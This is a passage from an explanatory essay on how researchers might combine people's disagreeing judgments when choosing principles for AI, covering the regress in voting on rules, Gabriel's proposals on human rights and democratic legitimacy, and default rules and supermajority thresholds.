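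If people disagree about the rules, researchers need another rule to combine their answers. Suppose each group in the X, Y and Z example judges a rule by the response it would select. Group A would rate majority rule at 70, protecting the worse-off group at 55 and averaging at 45. Group B would rate them at 10, 55 and 95. These are the groups' original ratings of X, Y and Z, so each rule selects itself when it is used to combine them. Asking people about the rules therefore reproduces the original dispute, and asking them how to combine those answers could do the same.

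Gabriel recognises this "prospect of regress" in proposals to let people vote on principles for AI. One way to stop the regress is to find a principle that nearly everyone accepts, perhaps for different reasons. He considers human rights a promising candidate because they have support in several religious and philosophical traditions. But people agree more easily on broad principles than on how to apply them. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that the guidelines converged on values such as fairness and privacy but differed on what those values mean and how to put them into practice. Similarly, a right to physical safety rules out helping with an assault, but it doesn't decide between responses that all respect that right.

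Researchers can also hide information that lets people favour themselves, as Weidinger and colleagues did. This can reduce selfish voting, but researchers must decide what to hide. Rawls's veil hides people's moral beliefs as well as their social position. Someone who thinks a religious duty should guide public decisions may reject a procedure that requires them to forget it.

Society could also stop the regress by adopting a procedure without proving that it is the best one. Gabriel argues that a democratic decision can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them, and he cites Sen's view that no perfect way of combining individual values is likely to exist. Most political institutions already rely on unproven procedures, and doing the same may be the most practical answer for AI. The choice of voters then becomes especially important. Conitzer and colleagues suggest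 selecting representative citizens' assemblies, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust.

The procedure also needs a default in case no rule wins. If adopting a new rule required two-thirds support, no rule in the example would pass, because group A has 60% of the votes and group B has 40%. The developer would probably keep using ordinary feedback training, which approximates a Borda count. Someone who prefers that outcome would have a reason to demand a two-thirds majority.

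Gabriel adds that people should continue to endorse a principle after they have seen it in practice. Researchers could test this by showing raters cases where a rule had overridden their preferences, then asking whether they still accepted the rule. If most did, the developer would have much better evidence that the rule was legitimate, but the rule could still be wrong. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.
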